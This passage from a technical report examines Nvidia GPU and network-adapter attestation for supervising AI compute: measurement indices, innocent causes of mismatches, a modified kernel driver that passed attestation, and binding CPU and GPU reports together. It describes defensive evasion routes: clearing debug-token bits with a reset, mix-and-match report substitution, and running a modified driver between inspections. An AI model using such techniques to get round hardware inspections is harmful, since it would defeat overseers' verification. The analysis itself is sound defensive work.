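where m(d, i) is the new measurement. Two 64-byte hashes per adapter come to 12.8 megabytes for 100,000 adapters. The verifier should file each baseline under the certificate that Nvidia installs during manufacture, because index 17 identifies only the model and an owner could otherwise swap one adapter for another.

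A baseline reveals changes, but it can't show that the original configuration was right, so an adapter altered before the first inspection would keep passing. To guard against this, the body could take the first reading before the owner receives the hardware. For index 12, it could also compare units of the same model and investigate any whose digest differs from the rest. That comparison would not work for index 13 if every unit has its own value.

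Baselines also produce false alarms. On Hopper GPUs, Nvidia repairs faulty memory by permanently programming fuses, which changes the hardware measurements. A body that keeps its own baselines would need repair records to recognise these changes as legitimate. It would also need to store the format version from index 1, because a firmware update can change what an index describes.

### One adapter, three possible mismatches

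If an adapter passed in January, but in March its signature is valid and its measurements fail, the most serious mismatch would be at index 11, the NIC firmware. Nvidia bases its network attestation on guidelines from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that writes specifications for data-centre hardware. The group's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) requires devices to run only firmware with a verified signature. If the adapter complies, the unexpected code is probably a genuine Nvidia release, and the next thing to check is the version number at index 8. A different version number means the verifier used the wrong manifest, and repeating the comparison with the right one should show whether the code is genuine.

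A matching version number with a different digest is more worrying. The firmware could be a special build for one customer, or an altered copy that reports the original's version. The body would have to ask Nvidia whether it ever signed an image with that digest. Index 16 may provide a cross-check because it holds a separate hash of the firmware code that runs after start-up. Nvidia does not specify whether that code includes the NIC firmware. If it does, indices 11 and 16 should both mismatch, and a mismatch at index 11 alone would suggest a measurement fault.

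If index 3 fails and the firmware hashes match, the adapter has the expected code with different OEM settings. A server manufacturer may have revised its configuration before Nvidia updated the manifest. This is more likely if every adapter from the same delivery reports the same new digest than if only one does. The body would need candidate configurations from the manufacturer to identify the changed setting.

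Index 14 can be read directly and shows the status of debug tokens, which are credentials that unlock functions for testing or support. It has two bits for each of three kinds of token. The lower bit shows that someone has applied the token since the last reset, and the upper bit shows that the token is active. A value of 1 means that someone applied a customer-support token that is no longer active. A value of 12, or 1100 in binary, means that a debug-firmware token is active now. Nvidia presumably issues these tokens, so it could confirm whether it had issued one for this adapter. Index 50 includes a device identifier and a nonce that might help to find the record.

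A reset presumably clears these bits, so an owner could use a token, reset the adapter and then pass inspection. The root-of-trust chips in Nvidia's switch trays also report how many times someone has installed a token. If that count survives resets, which Nvidia's table does not specify, an inspecting body could detect a token used between two inspections.

These mismatches need different responses. The Open Compute Project allows a platform to admit a device fully, admit it with reduced capacity, exclude it or disable it. A body could reasonably leave an adapter with unfamiliar OEM settings running during an inquiry and isolate one with unknown firmware, but only if it knows what the failing index covers.

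### When the documentation and the manifest disagree

A published table helps only if it agrees with the manifest. In April 2025 the IETF's working group on remote attestation examined Nvidia's manifest for one ConnectX-7 release, which used a newer format called CoRIM. Nvidia's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* describes how the company uses this format. Indices 2 to 5 held digests, as expected. Index 1 held a four-byte number missing from Nvidia's measurement table for that adapter, and the group interpreted it as a format version because the BlueField-3 has such a field.

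Nvidia's measurement table for the ConnectX-7 instead lists the 64-byte hash of fuses and straps at index 1. If the adapter does report that hash there, a verifier comparing measurements index by index would find a mismatch on every healthy unit. More likely, one of the documents is wrong, but anyone writing their own verifier would have to test a known good adapter to find out.

The working group also complained that the manifest named no profile, which is a statement of the conventions a manifest follows. Its reference entries identified the vendor but not the product, so software could not sort them by product without looking at identifiers elsewhere in the file. The signer's certificate was available only through a link inside the manifest, and the group suggested including the whole certificate chain with the signature. An organization that combined manifests from several manufacturers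 would need special handling for Nvidia's, though none of these problems weakens the signature.

### GPU entries without names

Nvidia's GPU manifests are far less descriptive. The Blackwell example in Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* labels its entries "Measurement_0", "Measurement_1" and so on, without explanation. The guide still had these labels in May 2026, and Nvidia does not appear to have published their meanings since. In *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, lripoll96 (2026), a user whose H100 failed at index 9, asked what that index covers. The software listed the source only as "Firmware".

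An outsider can partly work out what an index covers. Each index should be active in only one of the two manifests, which shows whether its reference value belongs to the driver or the VBIOS release. A reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* says that the GPU's measurements cover the VBIOS, fuses and firmware that the driver loads. Neither clue is enough to distinguish the GSP's firmware from SEC2's, or a security setting from a harmless one.

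The index names matter in Nvidia's switch trays, for example, where each root-of-trust chip keeps two copies of its own firmware and two of the firmware it protects. After an update, the chip copies the new version over the old one in the background, which can take a few minutes. Until it finishes, the inactive copy's measurement can fail to match Nvidia's reference values, which are correct only when both copies are identical. A verifier that knows which indices describe the inactive copies can wait and try again, but without named indices it could not tell this delay from a replaced firmware image.

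Nvidia might leave the GPU entries unnamed because a list of what the chip measures would also help an attacker see what it doesn't. This reason is fairly weak, since Nvidia already publishes such lists for its adapters and switches, and a determined attacker could learn a lot by comparing the manifests of successive releases. Nvidia may also want to rearrange the entries without breaking other companies' software. The ConnectX-9 allows for this with a format version at index 1 and a separate table for each version.

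Commercial secrecy is a better reason, because a full list of measured components would reveal part of the GPU's internal design to competitors. Other manufacturers do name theirs. Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* lists all ten measurable firmware components of the Alveo MA35D, a video-processing card. That card's report is easy to read, but it proves much less than a GPU's because the card does not support signed measurements.

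A regulator could ask Nvidia for a confidential statement of what each GPU index means, so Nvidia would not have to publish the list. The Open Compute Project already expects manufacturers to provide a similar statement describing how each device meets the project's requirements, which include rules on what to measure. The regulator would still be relying on Nvidia's description, but it could check parts of it by installing different official releases on a test GPU and seeing which indices changed.

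## Two H100 measurement failures: a reboot and a memory repair

In early 2026, a customer's H100 had a measurement mismatch at index 9 of its attestation report. Nvidia has not published what that index describes, so the customer had only the pattern of failures as evidence. The user lripoll96 reported the case as issue 132 in nvtrust, Nvidia's public repository for attestation software. Issue 90 in the same repository had already described a mismatch at that index.

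### The failures at index 9

The machine was an a3-highgpu-1g, a Google Cloud rental with a single H100. It ran as a confidential virtual machine under Intel TDX, Intel's technology for isolating a virtual machine's memory. It was also a Spot instance, a cheaper kind that Google can take back at short notice. The driver was version 580.126.09, the VBIOS was 96.00.CF.00.01, and the GPU was in full confidential mode. lripoll96 ran Nvidia's verifier on the machine itself and recorded these results:

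| Date (2026) | Event | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | The virtual machine rebooted | Failed at index 9 |
| 1 March, 17:19 UTC | Fresh start | Passed |
| 2 March, 12:01 UTC | The virtual machine rebooted automatically | Failed at index 9 |

A full stop and start from Google's console cleared the February failure, but further reboots did not. According to lripoll96, attestation passed consistently after a fresh start and failed after a reboot, whether the customer or Google had triggered the reboot.

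Every other check in the published output passed. The report had a valid signature and the right nonce, and none of the certificates had been revoked. The verifier found manifests for both the driver and the VBIOS, with valid signatures and matching versions. At index 9, the reference value was a SHA-384 digest beginning 4b3ed0f8, but the GPU reported one beginning c80a9b62. It reported the same digest on 19 February and 2 March.

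Two fields that might have helped, `secboot` and `dbgstat`, were empty. Their names suggest they show the GPU's secure-boot and debug status. lripoll96 attributed the empty fields to a known fault, citing a comment on issue 90 that included an internal Nvidia bug number.

Other customers can evidently run into the same problem. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a mismatch at index 9 as a known issue and says that Google and Nvidia are working on a fix. Its workaround is also a full stop and restart, and it warns that rebooting from inside the virtual machine does not help. The entry was still there on 5 December 2026, nine months after the March failure. Google Cloud's *Release notes* for confidential virtual machines had announced no fix up to 2 September. Neither company appears to have published a cause.

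### What could differ after a reboot

Random corruption would almost certainly have produced a different digest each time, so the GPU must have been in the same unexpected state on both dates. The most likely explanation is that something from the previous session stays in the GPU when the virtual machine reboots.

According to Google Cloud's *Suspend, stop, or reset Compute Engine instances*, a virtual machine loses its GPU when the customer stops it, but stays in the running state and continues to incur GPU charges when the customer resets it. A reboot from inside the machine presumably also keeps the GPU attached. Google's reset wipes the virtual machine's memory, so if a reboot does too, the leftover state must be on the GPU or the host.

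The H100's start-up order makes this plausible. The FSP starts when the GPU receives power, and the driver supplies the GSP's firmware later. If the GPU stays powered through a reboot without a full reset, the driver may load that firmware onto a chip whose earlier stages have not restarted.

Leftover state could then change a measurement in at least two ways. First, the GPU might hash each new measurement together with the previous value, as a TPM does. Loading a component with digest a once would produce H(0 || a), and loading it again without clearing the record would produce H(H(0 || a) || a). The manifest would not list the second value, even though the component was genuine both times. Second, the GPU might hash a setting that the previous session had changed.

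Comparing the digests from several reboots in a row could help separate these possibilities. Folding would give a new digest after each reboot, while a changed setting would probably give the same one every time. lripoll96 reported that the failure persisted across repeated reboots, but not which digests they produced.

A different signed release of the firmware explains the pattern less well. A stopped machine keeps its disks, so an unlisted release installed on the disk would still be there after a stop and start, and a fresh start should load the same GSP files as a reboot.

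Firmware in the GPU's own flash is harder to rule out, because Google may attach a different H100 when a stopped machine starts again. The pass on 1 March might have come from another card. A different card would not explain why attestation failed after the next day's reboot, unless that reboot also moved the machine to new hardware. lripoll96 described the February reboot as a "GCP reallocation". The GPU's identity certificates would show whether the card changed, but the published output does not include them.

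The VBIOS may have contributed. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes for the 580 drivers require at least version 96.00.D9 on an H100, and this machine had the older 96.00.CF. The same combination passed after a fresh start, so the version alone does not cause the mismatch, but the older VBIOS could still contain a fault that appears only after a reboot.

A deliberate change of mode is unlikely, since the GPU was in production mode when lripoll96 checked. But some other setting could change during the first session and last until Google detaches the GPU. An outside observer could not distinguish a changed setting from any other leftover state. The software labels the entry "Firmware", but that does not rule out a changed setting, because Nvidia's labels for its network adapters are sometimes imprecise.

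The timing does not exclude tampering, because an alteration that existed only in the GPU's memory would also disappear after a full reset. The better evidence against tampering is that the digest was the same on both dates and that Google treats the mismatch as a general fault. Someone who could get altered code past the GPU's signature checks would also have little reason to use it in a way that failed attestation after every reboot.

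Google operates the host, and customers use confidential computing partly to avoid having to trust the host's operator. A statement from Nvidia identifying the digest that begins c80a9b62 would therefore be stronger evidence than Google's explanation.

A supervising body might want its verifier to stop flagging rebooted machines. If the verifier ignored index 9, any value would pass, including the digest of altered firmware. Accepting only the known wrong digest, and only with this driver and VBIOS, would be safer, but still premature until Nvidia explains what state the digest represents. If that state weakens some protection, an owner could enter it on purpose by rebooting.

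The body could instead require a full stop and start before each inspection. This would avoid the false alarm, but it would also erase any alteration held only in memory.

### The memory repair

Other H100s failed because of a permanent change to the hardware. These GPUs use HBM3, memory built from stacks of chips that sit beside the processor and connect to it through many parallel channels. For certain Hopper GPUs, Nvidia introduced a repair that disables faulty channels by programming fuses in the GPU, which works normally afterwards. The repair happens during the diagnostics that precede a return to the manufacturer and is meant to reduce unnecessary returns.

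Disabling a channel also changed a measurement. Drivers before 550.127.05 did not recognise the new state as legitimate, so attestation failed on GPUs that had gone through Nvidia's repair process. Nvidia's advisory says such failures are not a security vulnerability.

Nvidia generates the reference values while building each driver and VBIOS release, according to its *RIM Introduction*, and this timing is part of the problem. If the engineers preparing a release do not allow for a later hardware change, the release's manifest will not contain the resulting measurement.

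The advisory identifies the affected releases by names such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_550.54.14, the form Nvidia uses for driver manifests. The values were therefore probably missing from the driver manifest, even though the change was in the GPU's fuses. An investigator who saw a mismatch against that manifest could easily suspect the wrong component.

The advisory's title covers releases up to 550.90.12, but its list of affected releases includes 550.113. If a verifier's exceptions were based on the title, they would not cover mismatches on repaired GPUs running driver 550.113.

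### Accepting a repaired GPU

Nvidia recommends driver 550.127.05 or later, which "correctly handles" repaired GPUs, but Nvidia does not explain how. It may have added reference values to the manifest or changed what the GPU measures.

The manifest format allows several values at one index. In Nvidia's example, each entry has an "alternatives" count and a numbered hash, Hash0. A new manifest could list an unrepaired GPU's digest as Hash0 and a repaired GPU's digest as Hash1. In the notation used earlier, R(i) would grow from {a} to {a, b}.

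This is convenient only if there are few possible repaired states. Suppose, for illustration, that a GPU has 80 memory channels and that the digest depends on which of them are disabled. There are 80 ways to disable one channel and 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 ways to disable two. With the unrepaired state, that makes 3,241 digests, or about 156 kilobytes at 48 bytes each. Allowing for a third disabled channel would add 82,160 more digests.

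Changing the measurement would avoid the long list. Firmware supplied with the new driver could leave the repair fuses out of the hash, or replace their values with a standard one before hashing. Repaired and unrepaired GPUs would then report the same digest. This would explain why Nvidia told customers to upgrade and did not revise the manifests for the old drivers, although it may just prefer not to revise manifests it has already issued.

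Either method lets more devices pass. If the manifest lists b, the verifier accepts any GPU in the state that b describes, however it got there. A GPU whose owner disabled a healthy channel would pass, as would one whose channel was faulty. If the hash leaves out the repair fuses, the verifier accepts every combination of them, including combinations that Nvidia never tested.

This probably matters little for memory channels, because disabling one does not obviously help anyone to read data or evade a usage limit. An extra value at a firmware index can matter much more. If a supervising body keeps an old release on its list so that slow upgraders do not cause false alarms, an owner who wants to exploit a flaw in that release can install it without causing a mismatch.

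The risk of a longer list comes from the states deliberately added to it. Accidental matches are not a concern, because even with 3,241 accepted digests, a random 384-bit value would match one with a probability of about 3,241 / 2^384, which is effectively zero.

A verifier that compares each index separately accepts every combination of the allowed alternatives. Suppose a manifest allows firmware a or b at one index and configuration c or d at another. Nvidia may have tested only a with c and b with d, but the verifier will also accept a with d and b with c. With n alternatives at each of k indices, n^k combinations pass, so three alternatives at each of five indices allow 243.

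A supervising body would also need to establish that a particular failure came from a repair. The advisory suggests that customers cite it to their security teams as confirmation, but an affected driver version does not show that anyone repaired that GPU. Upgrading the driver is a useful test, but it also replaces the GSP firmware on the host's disk, so it could remove an alteration there and produce the same pass. The GPU's diagnostic record would be stronger evidence, as would the same digest from another GPU with the same repair and driver.

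### Other innocent causes

A GPU in developer mode is meant to fail attestation. This cause is easy to rule out because Nvidia's command-line tool reports whether the GPU is in its production environment, as it did in the index 9 case.

Unsupported versions are also fairly easy to identify. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS and driver, with the status of their manifests. Nvidia also warns there that owners who install version 1.8.0 or later of the firmware for Hopper's multi-GPU boards have no supported way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier. If a supervising body had not yet obtained the new manifest, the owner could not count on reinstalling the old firmware to pass an inspection.

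Sometimes the manufacturer has not published the manifest. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a prospective buyer of the H200, a later Hopper GPU, pointed to a report that Nvidia's service had no manifest for one H200 VBIOS version, though it had one for an apparently newer version. The missing manifest was not evidence that anyone had altered the card, but without it a verifier had nothing to compare the card's VBIOS measurements with.

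Reference values can also expire. The certificates behind a manifest have validity periods, and Nvidia advises users to move to a newer driver or VBIOS when a manifest's certificate expires. A GPU could therefore pass one day and fail the next without any change to the device or its firmware. The cause should be identifiable from the date of the failures, since every GPU that relies on the same certificate would start failing at once.

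Updates can cause temporary mismatches between separate chips, as well as between the two firmware copies in a switch tray. Nvidia's *SPDM Reference Measurements* describes a system with two NVSwitch chips, which connect GPUs to one another. Nvidia publishes one set of reference values for both chips because they should run the same firmware. During an update, one switch may briefly have the new version while the other still has the old one, so those values cannot match both.

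Attestation can also fail because the verifier's software is out of date. In October 2025, Google warned that a firmware update had changed the format of attestation reports from virtual machines that use AMD's SEV-SNP, a counterpart to Intel TDX. Programs written for the previous format could break, and Google told users of one of them to upgrade. These failures concern the main processor and are not measurement mismatches, but a monitoring system that recorded only "attestation failed" would not distinguish them from mismatches.

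Someone therefore has to maintain the list of accepted values for as long as the hardware is in use. Each new firmware release needs a manifest before owners install it, and each permanent repair that changes a measurement needs a rule. A supervising body must also set a date to stop accepting each old release, or its list will gradually fill with firmware that has known flaws.

### Retrying, replacing and keeping the evidence

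Nvidia's guides give different advice on what to do after a mismatch. The guide for its older Python software recommends replacing a device that still fails after the user has checked its mode and versions. The guide that covers both the Python and C++ software recommends first resetting the device, reloading the driver and attesting again. It advises users to stop using the device and report it to the machine's owner if the mismatch remains. It lists incorrect settings, an altered device, altered software and harmful activity among the possible causes.

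Neither procedure would have worked well for a GPU with repaired memory. A customer could reset it, confirm production mode and install a supported driver such as 550.90.07, and the fuses would still cause a mismatch. Following the guides, the customer would then give up a working GPU, even though Nvidia had repaired it to avoid a return. Upgrading the driver, as the advisory recommends, solves the problem without replacing any hardware.

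In the index 9 case, lripoll96 could not reset the GPU from inside the virtual machine because Google does not allow it. The closest available alternative was to stop and start the machine. If Google then attached a different H100, the workaround in effect replaced the GPU, and the original may have gone to another customer without anyone examining it.

A supervising body investigating the device should therefore save the signed report and the GPU's certificates before anyone resets the device, and then change one thing at a time. It could attest again without a restart, then reboot, then fully reset the GPU, and finally update the driver. If the owner did all of this at once and attestation passed, the body would not know which step had removed the mismatch.

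The instruction to report a mismatch to the machine's owner would not suit supervision either, since the owner may be the suspect.

### What secure boot implies

The signature checks that Gu and colleagues describe should stop altered firmware from running, so an investigator needs to know whether they worked.

lripoll96 did confirm that Secure Boot was on, but the command checked the virtual machine, where the feature makes the operating system refuse GPU drivers without an accepted signature. The GPU checks its own firmware separately. The `secboot` field might have described those checks, but it was empty.

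If the GPU's checks work, unexpected code at a firmware index should be code that Nvidia signed but left out of the manifest. An ordinary old release is unlikely, because the verifier would use that release's own manifest. A test version, a build for a particular customer or a debugging build is more likely. A debugging build would deserve a supervising body's particular attention, because it might unlock functions that production firmware blocks while still carrying a valid signature.

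Settings and fuses can change without any unsigned code running. The HBM3 repair changed a measurement in this way, and a deliberate change to a security setting could do the same. Secure boot therefore makes altered code a less likely cause of a mismatch, but it does much less to rule out altered configuration.

If Nvidia confirms that it never signed code with the reported digest, and the investigator rules out a measuring fault, the remaining explanation is that secure boot failed while measurement kept working. Whether this can happen depends on the flaw. Suppose one start-up stage hashes the next, checks its signature and hands over control. A mistake in the signature check might let the first stage accept altered code with a bad signature. The first stage would still record the altered code's true digest, so the verifier would find a mismatch.

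A flaw that let an attacker run code inside the checking stage itself would be worse, because the attacker could skip the signature check and also record the digest the verifier expected. The altered firmware would then pass attestation. A supervising body that relied on mismatches would tend to catch attackers who had defeated only the signature check, but miss those who had taken over the measuring code.

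## A modified GPU kernel driver that passed attestation

An altered component can also pass attestation when every check on the GPU works correctly, if the GPU never measures that component. A developer described such a case in the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* (last reply February 2025, according to the forum index). While studying confidential computing on a Hopper GPU, the developer had compiled and loaded a modified version of Nvidia's kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system on the server's main processor. The developer assumed that Nvidia's "driver" manifest contained hashes of the driver's files and so expected a mismatch, but the measurements still matched.

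A reply in the thread explained that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but that Nvidia's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". The modified driver had presumably loaded the original firmware, so the GPU computed the usual digests.

The reply does not show whether its writer worked for Nvidia, and the writer was guessing on at least one point. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of H100s on Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS, gave the same explanation two months later, but it may have drawn on the thread, since it lists the same three measured items in the same order. The developer's result is better evidence. Changing and recompiling the driver would almost certainly change its hash, yet the driver passed attestation, so the manifest cannot contain a simple hash of the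 driver file.

Other documentation uses the word "driver" in the same misleading way. Google Cloud describes GPU attestation as verifying "the GPU driver, the GPU device, or both". Nvidia's attestation claims include the driver's version, but a modified driver can keep its original version number.

### What the GPU's report covers

Nvidia describes attestation in general as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". The GPU's report can support that claim only for part of the GPU, and it doesn't cover most of the software involved in a training run.

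| Component | In the GPU's report? | What else could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS, fuses and firmware loaded onto the GPU | Yes, where Nvidia chose to measure them | |
| Kernel driver | Version number only | Disk integrity checking or file measurement |
| Operating system | No | The virtual machine's start-up measurements |
| CUDA libraries, which programs use to run work on the GPU | No | Disk integrity checking or file measurement |
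| The program and the model | No | Measured software that records what it runs |
| Firmware in the network adapter and the rest of the server | No | Those devices' own reports |

The kernel driver is the most serious omission because it holds the keys that protect data travelling to the GPU. When confidential mode starts, the driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared secret. Gu and colleagues list the 44 keys derived from this secret: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the engines that copy data. CENSUS also counted 44 keys in use. A modified driver could give these keys to the host's operator, who could then decrypt the traffic.

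Sources disagree on whether attestation happens early enough to prevent this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the GPU as releasing its session keys only after attestation succeeds. Nvidia's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), puts the key exchange before attestation, and Gu and colleagues found that it happens before the main GSP firmware starts. If so, the driver already has the keys when a verifier first receives the GPU's report. A customer can still protect data by withholding it until attestation succeeds, but a successful GPU attestation would not reveal the modified driver.

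### Measuring the driver from the processor's side

The GPU cannot easily check the driver. In confidential mode, the driver runs in the virtual machine's private memory, and Nertney and Mandakolathur note that devices cannot access this memory directly. If the GPU relied on the driver to report its own hash, a modified driver could send the hash of the original. Software on the main processor can check the driver more reliably by hashing it before it runs.

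Intel TDX keeps several measurements for this purpose. CENSUS describes the main ones:

- MRSEAM is a hash of the TDX module, Intel's software that isolates the virtual machines.
- MRTD is a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, typically its firmware.
- RTMR0 to RTMR3 are registers that software extends during and after start-up, much like a TPM's.

The signed report, which Intel calls a quote, also has a 64-byte field called REPORTDATA that software in the virtual machine can fill with any value.

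Whether these measurements cover the driver depends on how the virtual machine was built. *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers in confidential virtual machines, describes a launch measurement that includes the firmware, kernel, initial file system and user programs. This measurement covers a driver in the initial file system, but does not by itself cover one on an ordinary disk that the machine mounts later.

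Linux can extend the coverage to a whole disk with an integrity-checking feature called dm-verity. A tool divides the disk image into blocks, typically 4,096 bytes each, and hashes each block. With SHA-256, 128 digests fit in one block, so the tool packs the digests into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats the process until one block of digests remains. The hash of that last block is the root hash. A disk of 2^34 bytes, about 17 gigabytes, has 4,194,304 data blocks. The levels of digests above them have 32,768, 256, 2 and 1 blocks.

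If the start-up measurements include the root hash, they cover the contents of the entire disk. Linux checks each block against the digests above it when reading it, and rejects any block that has changed. The disk must be read-only, so the driver has to be in the image from the start, and every driver update requires a new image and root hash.

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) suits machines whose files change. It hashes files as the system loads them, adds each digest to a log and extends a protected register with it. If IMA's policy covers kernel drivers, a modified driver leaves an unfamiliar digest that the administrator cannot remove from the register. Nvidia's GPU manifest does not include a reference value for the genuine driver, so the verifier needs its own, which it could get by hashing an official package. Nvidia publishes the source of its open kernel driver and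 offers signed packages for Red Hat's version of Linux.

IMA also needs the protected register to be available when it starts. Launchpad's *Pull-request to address TPM bypass issue* describes servers with Nvidia's Grace processors where IMA started before Linux had detected the TPM, so it switched to a "TPM-bypass" mode. IMA can still keep a log in that mode, but no TPM register protects the log, so an administrator with enough control could rewrite it. The proposed fix was to build the TPM's drivers into the kernel so that they load before IMA starts.

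Refusing to load unsigned drivers would prevent the problem as well as record it. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the virtual machine's kernel must check the signature of any driver that accesses hardware directly. Not every system enforces this. In *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100*, a user posted a log from a confidential virtual machine where the signature check on Nvidia's driver failed. Linux marked the kernel as "tainted" and loaded the driver anyway. The likely cause was a missing signature or key, and nothing suggests tampering, but a modified driver could have loaded the same way. A verifier therefore needs evidence that the kernel enforces signature checks, such as a measurement of its start-up settings.

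### Joining the CPU and GPU reports

A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report do not prove that both describe the same machine. Suppose an owner has two servers. Server A runs an approved virtual machine, and server B has genuine GPUs and a modified driver. If the owner sends A's CPU report with B's GPU reports, every signature and measurement can pass.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related "mix-and-match" attack. Its design ties a confidential virtual machine's report to evidence from a TPM, to show that both came from the same physical machine. The paper concerns the virtual machine's location, not its GPUs, but it relies on the same principle that one signed report must contain something that identifies the other.

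REPORTDATA provides a place for this. At 64 bytes it is too small for a GPU report, but it can hold a SHA-512 digest. Software in the virtual machine could set

REPORTDATA = H(nonce || GPU reports || public key)

The digest ties the CPU report to specific GPU reports, and the public key lets the client send data to the same virtual machine afterwards. If someone substitutes another GPU report, the digest no longer matches the signed value.

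Any software in a confidential virtual machine can write to REPORTDATA, so a dishonest program on server A could fetch server B's GPU reports, hash them and put the digest there. Besides checking the digest, the verifier must therefore recognise the program from the CPU measurements and establish that it accepts reports only from GPUs attached to its own machine.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from Manifold Labs and Intel. Anonymous owners rent out servers that customers have no reason to trust. Manifold supplies each owner with an encrypted disk image containing the Nvidia driver, and a key service releases the disk key only if the virtual machine's start-up measurements match the expected values. The owner can store the image but cannot read it or insert a driver of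 their choice.

About every 72 minutes, another participant sends a nonce, and the virtual machine returns a CPU quote. The quote's user-data field contains the GPU attestation result and other data about the machine, presumably as a digest, given the field's size. This protects the driver from the server's owner, but gives less protection against someone with administrator rights inside the virtual machine, who might load another driver after start-up. The regular checks would then repeat the original start-up measurements, unless the system also recorded the new driver.

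Intel returns one signed token with the results of its own check of the TDX quote and Nvidia's check of the GPU, but describes the CPU and GPU evidence as independent (Intel, 2026). In its sample token, the data listed with the CPU report is a nonce and a public key, with no digest of the GPU report. A verifier that uses such tokens should therefore find out what links the two reports.

It should also check both the GPU and CPU halves of the token. In Intel's sample, the overall GPU result is true, but the CPU platform's status is "OutOfDate" and the token lists six Intel security advisories. A policy that checked only the GPU result would accept that machine.

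### The CENSUS study

CENSUS tested whether a customer could verify both halves of a real system. It used early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors and H100s. Intel's combined service did not yet work there, so CENSUS joined the two checks itself:

1. The client sends a nonce to a server program inside the virtual machine.
2. The program creates a key pair and a certificate, and places the nonce and the certificate's hash in the CPU quote.
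3. The client verifies the quote's signature, measurements, nonce and certificate hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the program uses the same certificate.
5. The program attests the GPU and returns the result over that connection.
6. The client checks the result against its policy and uploads its workload to the same program.

The certificate ensures that the client gets the GPU result from the virtual machine it has just verified. But the program chooses the nonce for the GPU, so the client relies on the program to request a new report from the right GPU. The CPU measurements must therefore cover the program.

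CENSUS predicted some of those measurements. It packed an Ubuntu kernel, its initial files and its settings into one image, calculated the expected value of RTMR1 and got an exact match. It also used a Google tool to reproduce MRTD, the hash of the virtual machine's firmware. But Google does not publish that firmware's source code, so the match confirms which firmware started but not what it does. CENSUS found no way for outsiders to rebuild Intel's TDX module and check MRSEAM.

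CENSUS concluded that a malicious driver could still interfere with the key exchange, and recommended IMA, dm-verity or a similar check. In its own set-up, a script installed the drivers at first boot, after the processor had measured the virtual firmware. In the measurement test, the later registers stayed at zero, as CENSUS expected with that Linux boot method. If both tests used the same set-up, a modified driver would probably not have changed any register that CENSUS checked.

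CENSUS also concluded that Intel could derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key, and so could re-sign an altered quote without breaking the certificate chain, though it considered this unlikely. It found a bug in Intel's verification service, about which Intel was notified, and advised customers to compare each token with the original quote. A supervising body that required both reports would know more about each server, but it would depend on Intel as well as Nvidia.

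The GPU's report does not include the "GPU-Ready" setting, so an inspector cannot tell from the report whether the GPU was accepting work. CENSUS also found that driver version 565, which is newer than the version 550 specified in the deployment guide, crashed the virtual machine. An inspection rule that always required the newest driver could therefore take working machines out of service.

### Can attestation identify a workload?

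A supervising body may care less about the driver than about which program the GPU is running, for example whether it is training a large model or answering customers' questions. In *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, a forum user asked whether the GPU's report could identify the process, container or model that ran at a given time. Nobody had answered the question by August 2026.

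The attestation report, as Gu and colleagues describe it, contains no information about which model the GPU is running. Its measurements cover firmware and configuration, so two GPUs with the same firmware could report identical values while running different models. *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for attesting properties of large generative models, likewise assumes that an H100 attests to its own configuration. Evidence about the model has to come from software in the virtual machine.

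A launch measurement would not cover a container that a user downloads later, unless measured software checks and records it. Such software can identify programs fairly well. IMA can record the digest of each program that starts, and *EnclaveX* (2026) uses the SCONE platform to isolate individual applications, so a customer can decide whether to trust each service separately.

A program's digest still reveals little about the computation. The same training program can run for an hour on a small model or for months on a large one, depending on its settings and data. To show which run took place, the approved software would have to record the settings, the model and the amount of computation, and include a digest of that record in a signed report. The body would then have to trust the software's record-keeping as well as its identity.

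### When only the GPU's report arrives

Leaving the driver out of the GPU's report is a sound design for a cloud customer because the processor's side can measure the driver more reliably than the GPU can. Intel therefore recommends the combined check and says GPU-only attestation is not a complete solution. A customer who controls the virtual machine also has little reason to load a driver that leaks their own data. The developer on Nvidia's forum had changed their own driver, so no one else was deceived when it passed.

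This defence fails if the verifier receives only the GPU's report, which contains evidence about the GPU's firmware but not about the kernel driver, the operating system or the program. Intel's service accepts requests with only a GPU report, and Nvidia's toolkit has a separate mode for attesting GPUs outside confidential computing.

A GPU-only report can still be useful for supervision. A modified driver cannot forge the GPU's signature, so it cannot make altered firmware appear to match the expected measurements. If a usage limit is in measured GPU firmware and the GPU enforces it without the driver's help, the report can show that the GPU started with the right version of that firmware. But the owner can remove a limit in the kernel driver without changing the report. The GPU would also need to sign any usage count kept in its firmware, because the driver could otherwise change the count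 on its way to the inspector.

Adding a CPU report does not fully solve the problem when the owner is the suspect. The owner could start an approved virtual machine for the inspection, pass both checks, and later start another with a modified driver. Frequent checks would make this harder, but the owner could still run the modified driver between them. The supervising body could instead supply the virtual machine's image, as Manifold does, and require the GPU to refuse work from any other virtual machine. Current H100s do not enforce this rule, because whoever controls the virtual machine can manually set the GPU to "ready".

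## TPMSpy: testing what a machine measures as it boots

The modified driver passed attestation because the GPU never measured it. The report did not show this gap, and the developer found it only by testing a modified driver.

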